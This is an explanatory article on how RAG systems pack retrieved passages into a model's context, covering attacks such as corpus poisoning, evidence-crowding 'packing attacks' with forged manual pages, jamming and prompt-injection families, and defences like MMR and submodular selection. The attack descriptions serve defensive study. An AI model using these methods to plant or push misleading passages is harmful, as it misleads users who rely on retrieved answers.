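# Defending RAG context assembly with diversity constraints, source balancing and semantic-boundary truncation

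## How a RAG system decides what the model reads

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and passes some of the text it finds to a large language model, which writes an answer to the user's question. A language model on its own can draw only on its training data, which goes out of date and leaves out private files. With RAG, an operator can update the information available to the model by changing the documents, without retraining the model. Typical collections include equipment manuals, news archives, company filings and long chat histories.

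The search usually returns more text than the system will show the model, so another piece of software selects passages, puts them in order and cuts them to length. Engineers call this step context assembly, or packing. An attacker who can add documents to the collection can exploit this step to keep true evidence away from the model. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey by Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), describes packing as an important and little-studied point of attack. It lists three changes to the packing rules, among other remedies. Diversity constraints limit passages that resemble those already chosen. Source balancing limits how much any one document, author or website may contribute, and semantic-boundary truncation cuts text only where a sentence, paragraph or section ends. All three modify an ordinary pipeline, which works as follows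 when there is no attack.

### From documents to a candidate pool

Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) study assistants that answer factory workers' questions from machine manuals in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*. One of their example questions is what happens when a robot takes 1,000 milliseconds to stop although its stopping-time limit is set to 200 milliseconds. The answer depends on the definition of the limit, the robot's stopping behaviour and how the control system interprets both, and a manual may cover these in different places.

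Long before the worker asks a question, the system splits every document into passages, which engineers often call chunks. These are the pieces it retrieves and may show to the model. Their length is usually measured in tokens, the words and fragments of words in which a language model processes text. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, worked with 609 news articles containing 4.6 million characters, or 1.2 million tokens, so a token there was a little under four characters. They slid a window of 256 tokens along the text and obtained 6,296 passages. They point out that a passage typically loses its author, its date and its place in the document when it is split off. A system that will later limit passages by source must therefore store the origin of each one separately.

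Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that serves as coordinates. Training places texts with related meanings in similar directions. When the question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the system compares the two, most often by cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the question's vector, p is the passage's vector, and the result is the cosine of the angle between them. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. Finding passages by comparing vectors is called dense retrieval. *SpectRAG* (2026) contrasts it with the older method of matching keywords, which commonly uses a scoring formula named BM25. Many systems combine the two methods.

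Cosine similarity measures how closely a passage resembles the question, as the embedding model has learned to represent them. It does not measure who wrote the passage or whether it is true. A manual page giving the robot's limit as 200 milliseconds and a forged page giving it as 2,000 could score almost the same against the worker's question. Collections without forged pages have a milder version of this problem. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) looked for retrieved passages that do not contain the answer but still lead a model to give one. They showed the model one passage at a time, told it to abstain if the answer was missing, and called a passage a hard distractor if the probability of an answer exceeded 0.8. With dense retrieval, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages. Better retrievers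 returned more of the relevant passages but also more harmful distractors.

Many systems then add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and the retrieved passages together and sorts the passages again. All the passages retrieved for a question, before the system decides which to show, make up the candidate pool. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on product recommendations in a pipeline where the retriever passed ten documents to the reranker and the answering model received the first five. *CoRA-Bench* (Pardawala, Sukhani and colleagues, 2026) reranked much larger pools of up to 258 passages, each 512 tokens long.

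### The default packing rule

The context budget is the maximum number of tokens of retrieved text the model can receive. *Context-Picker* (2025) states the resulting problem as choosing which passages from a ranked pool to give the model within that budget. According to Bala (2026) in *Recall Is Not Enough*, the common practice is to add passages in order of relevance until they reach the budget, then truncate.

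Suppose that the robot question has a budget of 1,000 tokens and that each passage is 400 tokens long. The system first adds the top-ranked passage, which defines the limit, and then the second, which repeats the definition from a different manual. Only 200 tokens remain, so it keeps just the first half of the third passage, on stopping behaviour, and leaves out the fourth, on the control system. Although the search found everything needed for the answer, the model receives the definition twice and little of the rest.

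That outcome reflects three decisions. The first is selection. The rule chose passages by their individual scores, without checking whether the second passage added anything to the first. The second decision is order, which follows the ranking by default. *From Context to EDUs* (2025) instead describes a method that selects pieces of text by score under a token limit and then returns them to their original document order. Pardawala and colleagues also restore source order after selection. The third decision is truncation, or how to handle a passage that does not fit. Some packers cut it at the token limit, wherever that falls. Others drop it and stop, or skip it and try the next one down. Diversity constraints and source balancing change the selection rule, while semantic-boundary truncation changes where a passage is cut.

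### Why a budget remains

Early RAG systems had little choice but to select what the model read, because its context window, the most text it can take in at once, was small. Hamilton and colleagues recall that GPT-3.5 and the first versions of GPT-4 had windows of roughly 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 accepts up to 1.05 million, which is enough for a few whole manuals but not for larger collections. Banerjee and colleagues' 609 news articles, a small archive by commercial standards, would overflow that window.

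When all the documents fit in the model's context window, cost is the most obvious reason to select only some of them. Hamilton and colleagues asked two small OpenAI models 162 questions about three machines, once with retrieved passages and once with all three manuals in the prompt. Loading all the manuals took about 248,000 input tokens per question, against 8,400 for dense retrieval, and cost 26 times as much. With the larger model, each question cost nearly 19 cents instead of 0.7 cents. However, loading the manuals also gave more accurate results, with 73.1% of answers correct against 65.4% for retrieval.

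The evidence on speed is less consistent. *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026), which describes a deployed regulatory-compliance system, lists higher latency among the reasons selective retrieval stayed necessary, along with cost and competition for the model's attention. Hamilton and colleagues found no significant difference in latency between long prompts, which averaged 4.7 seconds, and dense retrieval, which averaged 5.4. They suggest that caching, network conditions and retrieval time may have hidden the effect of prompt length.

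Extra text can also make answers worse. Pardawala and colleagues tested this with BABILong, a benchmark that scatters a few supporting facts through more than 200,000 tokens of book text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 31.1% of questions correctly with the full text and 46.2% when BM25 had first reduced it to 32,000 tokens. Shortening the text did not always help. On the same questions, dense retrieval scored 30.3%, and a method that compresses text by deleting tokens scored 12.1%. On questions about financial reports, the full text scored 72.4%, while BM25 and dense retrieval each scored 69.3%.

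Flash-Lite is a small model, and stronger models perform better on easy material. In a test by Banerjee and colleagues that hid two related facts among thousands of unrelated ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at or above 98% accuracy on inputs of up to a million characters. Distraction therefore depends on the model and the material, and an operator with a strong model and a clean collection may have no reason other than cost to keep a budget small.

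### Position effects

In the 2024 paper *Lost in the Middle*, Nelson Liu and colleagues moved the one document containing the answer through a prompt full of irrelevant documents. Models used it well at the beginning or end and poorly in between, an effect now named after the paper. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle. The finding shaped much later thinking about document order.

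Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on newer models. They gave each model 20 documents, with the useful one at one of five positions, and used 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap between the best and worst position was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone. Most models still did slightly better when the useful document was at either end of the list. For some large models, the gap was wider in other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. It nearly vanished when DeepSeek's models reasoned at length before answering.

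Whether a model favours the start or the end of its context varies. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that large models reading natural text usually recall the most recent part best, though one case showed the opposite. The review of earlier work in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) finds that some models favour the start and others the end, and that the bias shifts with context length.

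These experiments don't reflect real candidate pools, which are full of passages that resemble the answer. Li and colleagues, for example, filled the other 19 places with documents drawn at random. Cuconasu and colleagues tested both kinds of pool on models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the controlled version, with the relevant passage first among five and only weak distractors after it, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 80.8% of questions correctly. One hard distractor in the middle reduced that to 75.1%, and the same distractor in last place, next to the question, reduced it to 72.9%. They then took the top five passages from real retrieval pipelines and compared several orderings, including ones designed around each model's preferred positions. None did significantly better than random shuffling. A preferred position increases the influence of any passage placed there, and a top-ranked passage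 in a real pipeline is sometimes evidence and sometimes a distractor.

This makes passage order the least promising of the three packing decisions for a defender, at least with large models. Including a misleading passage hurt Qwen's performance more than the passage's position did.

### Measuring what reached the model

Experiments on attacks and defences need at least three metrics. Attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. Clean accuracy is the share of questions the system answers correctly when no attack is present. It is needed because a system that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Evidence survival rate is the share of legitimate evidence passages that remain in the context under attack. If the context would normally hold four such passages and an attack leaves one,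 the rate is 25%.

The attack success rate does not count attacks that crowd out the evidence and leave the model with no answer, or with a wrong answer that the attacker did not choose. The user still doesn't get the correct answer in these cases. Evidence survival captures this harm, but few studies report it, and Palanisamy and colleagues note that poisoning benchmarks have not standardised it. Readers need to check whether a study measures survival against all the evidence in the collection or only against the evidence that was in the context before the attack.

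Attack success rates also depend on how much of the pipeline the experiment ran. Many earlier studies of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document to steer the model, placed the altered document directly into the model's context. Yin and colleagues put such documents back into the collection and reran the search. About a fifth of those that had ranked tenth fell out of the top ten because the attacker's edits had made them a worse match for the question.

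The most common measure of retrieval is recall@k, the share of the evidence that appears among the first k retrieved passages. It can reveal search failures. In Banerjee and colleagues' news archive, the top ten passages held at least one of the needed facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. However, recall is computed on the candidate pool before packing, and the model reads only what remains after packing.

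Bala measured the difference on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one document. Among cases where the top five results contained every needed document, a text match failed to find the answer in the packed context 27% of the time. The model's response matched the reference in 50% of cases where the answer was found and 11% of cases where it was not. The 27% figure is not an estimate for ordinary systems, because the budget was only 160 tokens and the text match missed some paraphrased answers. It does show that packing can lose the answer even when retrieval finds every needed document.

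*post-graph-rag* (2026) describes the same problem arising by accident in a working question-answering system. The system had a default budget of 4,000 tokens, half of it reserved for document passages, and its packer added passages until one did not fit, then stopped. If the first passage was larger than the whole document share, as a long chat session or a section of a financial filing often was, the model received no document text and answered that no information was available. The system's developers first investigated and ruled out retrieval coverage, the wording of refusals and the handling of dates. They then changed the packer to clip oversized passages instead of discarding them, and removed the default budget. Accuracy on 78 questions about company earnings calls rose from 0.385 to 0.718, but because the two changes were made together, the result does not show how much of the gain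 came from clipping and how much from giving the model more text. Recall measurements had not revealed the problem because the retriever had been finding the passages all along, so the developers advise logging how many retrieved characters reach the prompt.

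## What a packing attack is

In a packing attack, an attacker tries to control what goes into the model's context by exploiting how a RAG system selects, orders or cuts passages. The attacker can do this without breaking into the system, by adding documents that its ordinary packing rule will favour, so that they take up space needed for the true evidence.

Take the factory worker's question about the robot again, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. The robot took 1,000 milliseconds to stop, and the true limit is 200. Suppose an attacker has added two forged manual pages, A1 and A2, which both give the limit as 2,000 milliseconds and so make the slow stop look normal. The genuine evidence is in two shorter passages. E1 states the true limit, and E2 explains what the control system does when the robot exceeds it. The search finds all four passages, but the forged pages score slightly higher.

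| Passage | Length in tokens | Relevance score | Tokens the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (forged) | 450 | 0.92 | 450 |
| A2 (forged) | 400 | 0.90 | 400 |
| E1 (genuine) | 200 | 0.88 | 150 |
| E2 (genuine) | 180 | 0.85 | 0 |

If B is the budget and L₁, L₂ and so on are the lengths of the passages in ranked order, then under the default rule the number of tokens the model receives from passage i is

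max(0, min(Lᵢ, B − (L₁ + … + Lᵢ₋₁)))

The sum in the inner brackets is the space taken by higher-ranked passages. For E1 that is 850 tokens, which leaves 150, so the system cuts off the last quarter of the passage. No space remains for E2, and forged text makes up 85% of the assembled context.

The evidence survival rate here is 50% if a fragment of E1 counts as surviving and zero if only whole passages count. Measured in tokens, it is 39% (150 of 380). A packer that leaves out any passage too long for the remaining space would do worse, because neither E1 nor E2 fits into 150 tokens and only the forged pages would reach the model.

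### Poisoning, injection and packing

Corpus poisoning means adding documents to the searched collection to change the system's answers. The search must first return a planted document for it to have any effect. *CiteShade* (2026) measured how often this happens in a small collection of about 500 documents. Planted documents built from single-sentence templates reached the top five results 26% to 39% of the time, while those written by a language model did so 97% of the time.

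A packing attack begins once planted passages are in the candidate pool, so it is usually the second stage of a poisoning attack, though many poisoning attacks involve no packing. In the *CiteShade* test, the planted document ranked first for 44% of questions, but the true evidence had a median rank of 1, so the two competed and neither pushed the other out. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) studied "jamming", in which a single planted document makes the system decline to answer. They found that the planted document's content caused the refusals, rather than the loss of the clean document it replaced. Reserving space for the evidence would do little against either attack, because the evidence was mostly already in the context.

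Unlike prompt injection, a packing attack doesn't need to give the model instructions. A1 and A2 could be ordinary technical prose with one wrong number in it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, distinguishes corpus poisoning, where the planted document serves as misleading evidence, from prompt injection, where it carries commands. But Shafran and colleagues class RAG poisoning as a kind of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's text reaches the model through third-party data. Packing and prompt injection overlap when a planted passage takes up space and also contains an instruction to disregard the other sources.

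A packing attacker can influence which passages compete for space but cannot alter the genuine ones. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) considers a more powerful attacker who can rewrite passages after retrieval, for example through a compromised cache, without being able to change which passages the search returns. No packing rule would help if someone had rewritten E1 itself.

An operator can check whether packing contributed to a wrong answer by comparing the candidate pool with the final context. If E1 and E2 reached the model whole, the packing rule did not cause the error. If they were in the pool but missing from the context, the packing rule dropped them, though not necessarily because of an attack. *Financial Evidence Crowding* (2026) looked for this kind of loss in ordinary searches of financial documents, with no planted passages. Of 571 questions, 240 had their evidence in the top ten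 results and 147 did not have it even in the top 100. For the other 184, the search found the evidence but ranked it too low, and the paper attributes 80 of those cases to crowding by other passages. Reordering the same results raised recall in the top ten from 0.420 to 0.492. Missing evidence is therefore weak proof of an attack, and a rule that reduces crowding may be useful even without one.

### Four strategies

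Palanisamy and colleagues list four common strategies for manipulating the context: length domination, semantic saturation, instruction overshadowing and ranking exploitation. They do not define the terms, but the way the default rule works suggests what each one involves.

Length domination exploits the fixed budget. The default rule ranks passages by relevance alone, so it doesn't penalize a long passage for the space it takes from others. If A1 and A2 had been 200 tokens each, all four passages would have fitted into 780 tokens, and the conflict between them would have appeared in the model's context.

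Ranking exploitation relies on the rule adding passages from the highest score down. If A2 had scored 0.84 instead of 0.90, the system would have admitted A1, E1 and E2 whole and cut A2 to 170 tokens. Attackers can achieve high scores. Shafran and colleagues' planted documents appeared among the retrieved passages for more than 97% of their target questions. The documents ranked first 82% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries answered from Wikipedia, and 50% of the time on MS MARCO, a similar set built from Bing searches.

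Semantic saturation fills the context with passages that make the same point. Because the default rule ignores repetition, A2 gets 400 tokens even though it only restates A1. The repetition may also make the false limit look corroborated. An attacker can word each copy differently, so a defence that looks for similar text may miss them.

Instruction overshadowing is the closest of the four to prompt injection. Presumably it means planted text that competes with the operator's instructions for influence over the model. Its success depends mostly on how the model treats its context, so changes to packing can address it only indirectly, by reducing the attacker's share of the text.

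Palanisamy and colleagues argue that packing attacks are hard to detect because each document may look harmless and relevant when examined alone. They attribute the damage to how the documents and the packing rule interact. The robot example fits this account. With A1 but not A2 in the pool, the forged and genuine passages total 830 tokens, and with A2 but not A1 they total 780. The model receives all the evidence in both cases and loses some only when both forged pages are present. A filter that checks passages one at a time might still reject a forged page because its content is false, but it could not detect the displacement, which neither page causes alone.

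An exception to this argument is a single relevant passage of 900 tokens at the top of the ranking. It would crowd out most of the evidence on its own, but a simple limit on passage length would stop it. The case for changing the packing rules is strongest against attacks that use several passages of ordinary length.

### The evidence behind the recommendation

Besides the three changes to the packing rules, Palanisamy and colleagues recommend adaptive summarisation, evidence attribution (linking statements in the answer to passages) and faithfulness verification (checking that the passages support the answer). They also want the defences to be light enough for phones and other small devices, where heavy checking would cancel the speed and energy savings of running locally. Their survey includes no original experiments, so the support for this advice has to come from the two works they cite.

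*Out-of-context and out-of-scope* (Zühlke, Kudenko and Nejdl, 2026) showed that fine-tuning a language model on a few short descriptions of a behaviour can make the model adopt it. This manipulation works through training data, before any passage is retrieved or packed. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Freda Shi and colleagues, 2023) showed that models solved fewer school arithmetic problems when the problems included irrelevant sentences. This result supports the premise that unneeded text does harm, but neither paper tests a rule for choosing which passages to pack.

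The citations for the attacks are also indirect. One is to Jinyan Su and colleagues' evaluation of corpus poisoning. Another is to an attack by Jerry Wang and Fang Yu, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) describes as adding a short string to the user's query so that a chosen wrong document ranks higher. This attack targets retrieval and requires control over the query. The third is to *Lost in the Middle*, which involved no attacker.

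Palanisamy and colleagues partly acknowledge the gap by listing the lack of formal models of evidence displacement as an open problem. Their recommendation is best read as a design argument that the default rule has identifiable weaknesses and that each defence removes one. Their sources do not show whether the defences work or what drawbacks they have.

### Which attacks reach the model

A planted passage has to get through the search and usually a reranker before it can compete for space. Yin and colleagues measured how many do, using seven published prompt-injection attacks designed to push a product into a shopping assistant's recommendations. For each query, they edited the product page that originally ranked tenth, when the answering model received only the top five. An attack counted as successful if the product appeared among the assistant's three recommendations. They ran 200 queries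 with keyword search and 200 with dense retrieval, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for both reranking and answering.

The attacks belong to three families. Instruction override inserts a fixed command. Gradient-based attacks use a model's internal calculations to find effective strings of tokens. In the third family, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the planted text in response to the target system's output. The table gives averages over the two search methods. In the "frozen" condition, Yin and colleagues put the edited page straight into the reranker's input, as if the search were certain to return it.

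| Attack family | Success with frozen search results | Edited pages still in the top ten after a real search | Success in the full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override (one attack) | 44% | 59% | 15% |
| Gradient-based (three attacks) | 1–2% | 71–77% | 2% or less |
| Rewritten by a language model (three attacks) | 50–57% | 88–95% | 40–54% |

Instruction override looked strong with frozen search results, but about four in ten of its edited pages dropped out when a real search was run. The rewritten pages stayed in the results because they were on topic. One of the rewriting attacks did slightly better in the full pipeline than with frozen results, because its text overlapped so much with the query that the search ranked it higher. A packing attack would also need on-topic passages to be retrieved, and passages like A1 and A2 easily qualify because they are ordinary prose on the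 right subject.

Yin and colleagues also isolated one packing decision, the cut from ten passages to five. With the search results held fixed, adding the reranker raised attack success by an average of 16.5 percentage points when the model saw all ten passages. Showing the model only the top five reduced that increase by 4.6 points. For one of the rewriting attacks, success fell by 17 points because its pages often ranked sixth to tenth. Instruction override reliably reached the top five, so its success fell by only half a point. A tight context limit therefore helps against attacks that rank moderately well but does almost nothing against those that rank at the top.

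In the same experiments, off-the-shelf detectors missed the two most successful attacks almost entirely, but a small detector that Yin and colleagues trained on examples from 104 queries caught all seven. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 96.9% when half the pages were attacks. The detector learns patterns in the text of individual pages. Forged manual pages that contain no commands may lack these patterns, so this result may not carry over to packing attacks. The experiments also used only one edited page per query, so the attack results don't show the effect of several planted passages competing together for a token budget.

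### Showing the model more passages

One possible defense is to show the model more text. All four passages in the robot example fit into 1,230 tokens, and current models accept hundreds of times that. The extra passages should also help by surrounding the planted text with genuine text that contradicts it.

The first benefit is real, but an attacker can easily undo it. If the operator raises the budget to 1,230 tokens, the attacker can add a third forged page of 400 tokens. If that page also outranks the evidence, E1 and E2 are both left out completely. The attacker writes the page only once, but the operator has to process the extra tokens for every question.

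Three studies have conflicting results on the second benefit. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) planted one document per question to provoke what they call soft failures, fluent replies that discuss the topic without committing to an answer. Showing the model more genuine passages did not protect against this attack on Natural Questions. As the total number of passages rose from four to ten, the attack's success rate rose from 85.6% to 92.2% with Mistral-7B. With two Llama-2 models, it rose by one or two points and stayed above 93%.

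Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared their method, which finds planted texts after users report wrong answers, with retrieving many more passages. They planted five texts per question, so the default context of five passages could consist entirely of planted texts. With 50 passages, planted texts could make up at most a tenth of the context. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini as the answering model and PoisonedRAG, a widely used poisoning attack, in its version for attackers without access to the retriever.

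| Question set | Attack success, 10 passages | 20 passages | 50 passages | Correct answers, 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 84% | 78% | 72% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | 82% | 84% | 82% | 14% |
| MS MARCO | 72% | 64% | 56% | 36% |

The success rate with five passages was 100% because Zhang, Liu and colleagues kept only the questions on which the attack worked. Repeating the test could only lower that rate, so part of the apparent improvement may be chance. Each figure is also based on just 50 questions, so the two-point differences for HotpotQA each represent a single question. Even if all of the improvement was real, the attack still worked more than half the time with ten times as many passages. Removing the planted texts that the traceback method had identified was far more effective, reducing attack success to zero on Natural Questions and MS MARCO and to 6% on HotpotQA.

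The results from Shafran and colleagues support the objection more. With one planted document, increasing the number of passages from three to ten cut the success rate of their jamming attack from 72% to 26% on Vicuna-7B. On Llama-2-7B, the rate rose from 60% at three passages to 66% at five, then fell to 51% at ten. Their attack produces unnatural text tuned to one system, which may be easier to dilute than the fluent documents in the soft-failure study. *InceptionRAG* (2026) reports success rates of 88% and 90% with two planted documents among ten passages, though fluent text does not guarantee success.

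All three depth tests used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model might make better use of the extra evidence. The tests also measured dilution more than displacement. None reported an evidence survival rate, so it is unclear how often the model lacked the evidence and how often it had the evidence but still answered from the forgery.

Longer contexts can also reintroduce truncation. Shafran and colleagues found that with seven passages, some prompts already exceeded their models' context windows, and they warn that prompts that overflow the window lose text. Newer models have much larger windows, but any operator who limits prompt length to save money will face the same problem with longer prompts.

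Retrieving more passages without raising the token budget helps only if the selection rule uses something besides rank, such as whether a passage repeats one already chosen. If the search returns 50 candidates instead of four but the budget stays at 1,000 tokens, the default rule still gives the model A1, A2 and three-quarters of E1, because they fill the budget.

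## How diversity constraints choose passages

The default rule selects A2 for its relevance alone, even though A2 only repeats A1. A diversity constraint is a selection rule that limits or penalises passages similar to those already chosen, so A2's selection would also depend on how similar it is to A1.

Engineers can build such a rule in three ways. A hard limit rejects any passage whose similarity to a chosen passage exceeds a threshold. If A1 and A2 have a cosine similarity of 0.95 and the threshold is 0.90, the system leaves A2 out, however relevant it is. A soft penalty only lowers the score of a similar passage, so the system can still choose A2 if no remaining passage scores higher. A reward for new content raises the score of a passage that covers words or subjects the context lacks. A2 gains little from this reward because A1 already covers the same content.

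Filters that delete suspicious groups treat the resemblance between A1 and A2 as a sign of an attack and remove both from the candidate pool. A diversity constraint does not assess whether passages are genuine. If it starts from the most relevant passage, it keeps A1, so one forged page still reaches the model. But its mistakes do less harm, because when two genuine manuals repeat the same limit, it keeps one, while a filter may delete both.

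### Maximal marginal relevance

The best-known soft penalty is maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, which Carbonell and Goldstein introduced in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries* (1998). It chooses one passage per round, always the passage i with the highest value of

λ · rel(i) − (1 − λ) · max sim(i, j)

Here rel(i) is the relevance of candidate passage i to the question, and sim(i, j) is its similarity to a passage j already in the context. The maximum is taken over all the chosen passages, so only the closest match counts. A candidate that repeats one chosen passage gets the same penalty as a candidate that repeats five. The weight λ ranges from 0, where MMR selects only for dissimilarity to the chosen passages, to 1, where it reproduces the ordinary relevance ranking.

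Suppose that in the robot example λ is 0.7 and the similarity is 0.95 between A1 and A2, 0.60 between E1 and E2, and 0.50 between every other pair. No passage has been selected before the first round, so each score is 0.7 times the relevance.

| Passage | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (forged) | **0.644** | chosen | chosen |
| A2 (forged) | 0.630 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| E1 (genuine) | 0.616 | **0.466** | chosen |
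| E2 (genuine) | 0.595 | 0.445 | **0.415** |

A2 drops from second place to last once A1 is selected. MMR then selects E1 and E2, and the three passages take up 830 tokens. A packer that cuts passages to fit would fill the remaining 170 tokens with the start of A2. The evidence survival rate rises to 100%, and the forged share of the context falls from 85% to 62%. The context now contains both the true limit and the false one, and the model could still answer with either.

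The result depends on λ. At 0.9, MMR still chooses E1 second, but A2 then beats E2 by 0.715 to 0.705 and takes the last 350 tokens. Lowering λ strengthens the penalty for similarity, and even 0.7 can make it too strong. If the pool also held a 300-token page about the robot's warranty, with a relevance of 0.70 and a similarity of only 0.20 to everything else, that page would score 0.430 in the third round, beating E2 and leaving it just 50 tokens. The warranty page would win because it is different, although the worker has no use for it. E2 would lose because it resembles E1, since the formula does not distinguish repetition from two pieces of evidence on the same subject.

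Carbonell and Goldstein designed MMR for people reading search results and summaries. In their pilot study, four of five undergraduates chose it over ordinary ranking for a search task. Software developers later applied it to RAG. Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Balance*, note that LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building RAG systems, let developers turn on MMR with a single setting but give no guidance on when to do so.

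Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AdaGReS*, use a penalty that adds up a candidate's similarity to every chosen passage. The gain from adding a candidate x is

α · sim(q, x) − β · Σ sim(x, c)

where q is the question, the sum runs over the chosen passages c, and α and β are weights. Selection stops when no remaining passage has a positive gain, even if there is space left. With α at 1 and β at 0.65, this method also chooses A1, E1 and E2, but A2's gain is then −0.37, so A2 stays out altogether.

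Peng and colleagues calculate β separately for each question, and their formula lowers it when the candidates are more alike on average. That suits an ordinary pool, where a strong penalty could leave the context half empty. It could also weaken a defence, because an attacker who planted many near-copies would raise the average similarity and so reduce the penalty on each copy. The method's selections overlapped more with the reference passages than those of ordinary ranking on both Natural Questions and a repetitive collection of drug documents, although they describe the gain on the drug documents as limited. They assessed the effect on answers only by having people compare responses to a set of representative questions.

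### Choosing a set under a token budget

Neither MMR nor AdaGReS divides a passage's value by its length, so a 450-token passage ranks the same as a 45-token passage with the same scores. Budgeted submodular selection can correct for this. It assigns a score F(S) to every set S of passages and searches for the highest-scoring set that fits the budget.

A score is submodular if it has diminishing returns. For any set S, any larger set T that contains S, and any passage x outside T,

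F(S ∪ {x}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {x}) − F(T)

A passage adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains the small one. For example, A2 may add a lot to an empty context but little to one that already holds A1.

Bala applies this idea to snippets, short extracts from the retrieved documents, with the score

F(S) = Rel(S) + 0.5 QueryCov(S) + 0.4 Repr(S) + 0.3 Div(S)

in which each part ranges from 0 to 1. Rel is the total relevance of the snippets, based on their wording. QueryCov measures how many of the question's distinct content words appear somewhere in the set. Once one snippet contains "stopping", another snippet with that word earns nothing more for it.

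Repr gives a higher score to a set that resembles the candidate pool as a whole. For each candidate, it adds up the similarity to the chosen snippets, then caps the total at 30% of that candidate's similarity to the entire pool. The cap keeps near-copies from repeatedly raising the score for the same candidates. Div favors selections spread across documents by taking the square root of each document's total relevance and adding the results. Before scaling, two snippets with a relevance of 1 contribute 2 if they come from different documents, but about 1.4 if they come from the same one.

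Two of these parts look weak against an attacker. Div gives A1 and A2 full credit as separate sources because they are separate documents. Repr might even help an attacker who floods the pool with forged pages, since a page that resembles dozens of planted copies would count as highly representative.

Checking every possible set would take too long, so Bala builds one greedily:

1. Start with an empty set.
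2. For each snippet that still fits, divide the increase in F by the snippet's length in tokens.
3. Add the snippet with the highest result, then return to step 2 until nothing fits or the set reaches a maximum number of snippets.
4. Compare the finished set with the best single snippet that fits the budget, and return whichever scores higher.

The last step guards against a weakness of choosing by gain per token. Suppose the budget is 100 tokens and the choice is between a one-token snippet worth 0.02 and a 100-token snippet worth 1. The one-token snippet has twice the value per token, so it is chosen first, and the more valuable snippet no longer fits.

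In the robot example, with relevance alone as the score, dividing by length ranks the passages E2 (0.0047 per token), E1 (0.0044), A2 (0.0023) and A1 (0.0020). The packer takes E2, E1 and A2, which leaves too little room for A1. Both pieces of evidence are included because they are short. Dividing by length removes the advantage that long passages have under the default rule, but it gives an advantage to short passages, which an attacker can also write.

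Greedy selection does not always find the best set, but some versions provably always reach a fixed fraction of the best possible score. According to Bala, the stronger guarantees for a token budget require partial enumeration, which means trying many small starting sets and completing each one greedily. The implementation omits this step, and Bala claims no guarantee when describing the algorithm, although the paper's discussion later lists one as an advantage. Even a valid guarantee would apply only to F, and a forged page can score as well on F as a genuine one. *Principled and Scalable Diversity-Aware Retrieval via Cardinality-Constrained Binary Quadratic Programming* (2026) instead optimises the whole set at once, on the grounds that greedy methods sacrifice recall too early.

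### A comparison without an attacker

Bala compared several packing rules on 500 HotpotQA questions, repeated with three random seeds. Every rule started with the same snippets and had a 160-token budget, and Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, wrote the answers. F1 measures word overlap between the answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1.

| Packing method | F1 | Exact matches | Average tokens used |
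|---|---|---|---|
| Compression (LLMLingua-2) | 0.326 | 23.3% | 130 |
| Default rule | 0.400 | 30.6% | 151 |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 0.410 | 31.3% | 152 |
| Hand-tuned rule | 0.429 | 33.1% | 152 |
| Submodular selection | 0.451 | 35.9% | 146 |

Submodular selection beat the default rule by 0.051 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.072) and used slightly fewer tokens. MMR gained only 0.010. In the run that Bala reports in most detail, MMR brought all the needed documents into the context for 41.8% of questions, compared with 44.8% for the default rule and 57.8% for submodular selection. MMR avoids repetition but has no term for covering the different parts of a question, so it helped little.

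Bala explains the differences with a measure called answer-in-context, which equals 1 if the reference answer appears as an unbroken string in the packed text and 0 otherwise. On HotpotQA, the average F1 was 0.596 when the answer was in the context and 0.123 when it was not. Recall in the top five results explained 8.5% of the variation in F1, and adding answer-in-context raised that to 25.7%. LLMLingua-2, which shortens text by deleting tokens, often broke up the answer. Its average answer-in-context was 0.243 lower than that of submodular selection.

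The measure also predicted a case in which better packing did not help. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of questions that draw on several documents, submodular selection brought in more of the needed documents than the hand-tuned rule did, but it did not bring in more answers, and F1 did not improve. For answers too long to appear word for word, Bala uses a graded version of the measure that checks for the answer's words close together.

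A test of attacks needs an attack success rate alongside answer-in-context and evidence survival. Answer-in-context is 1 if the context contains E1 in full, even if the model also reads A1 and A2 and repeats their false limit. Evidence survival also doesn't measure this failure.

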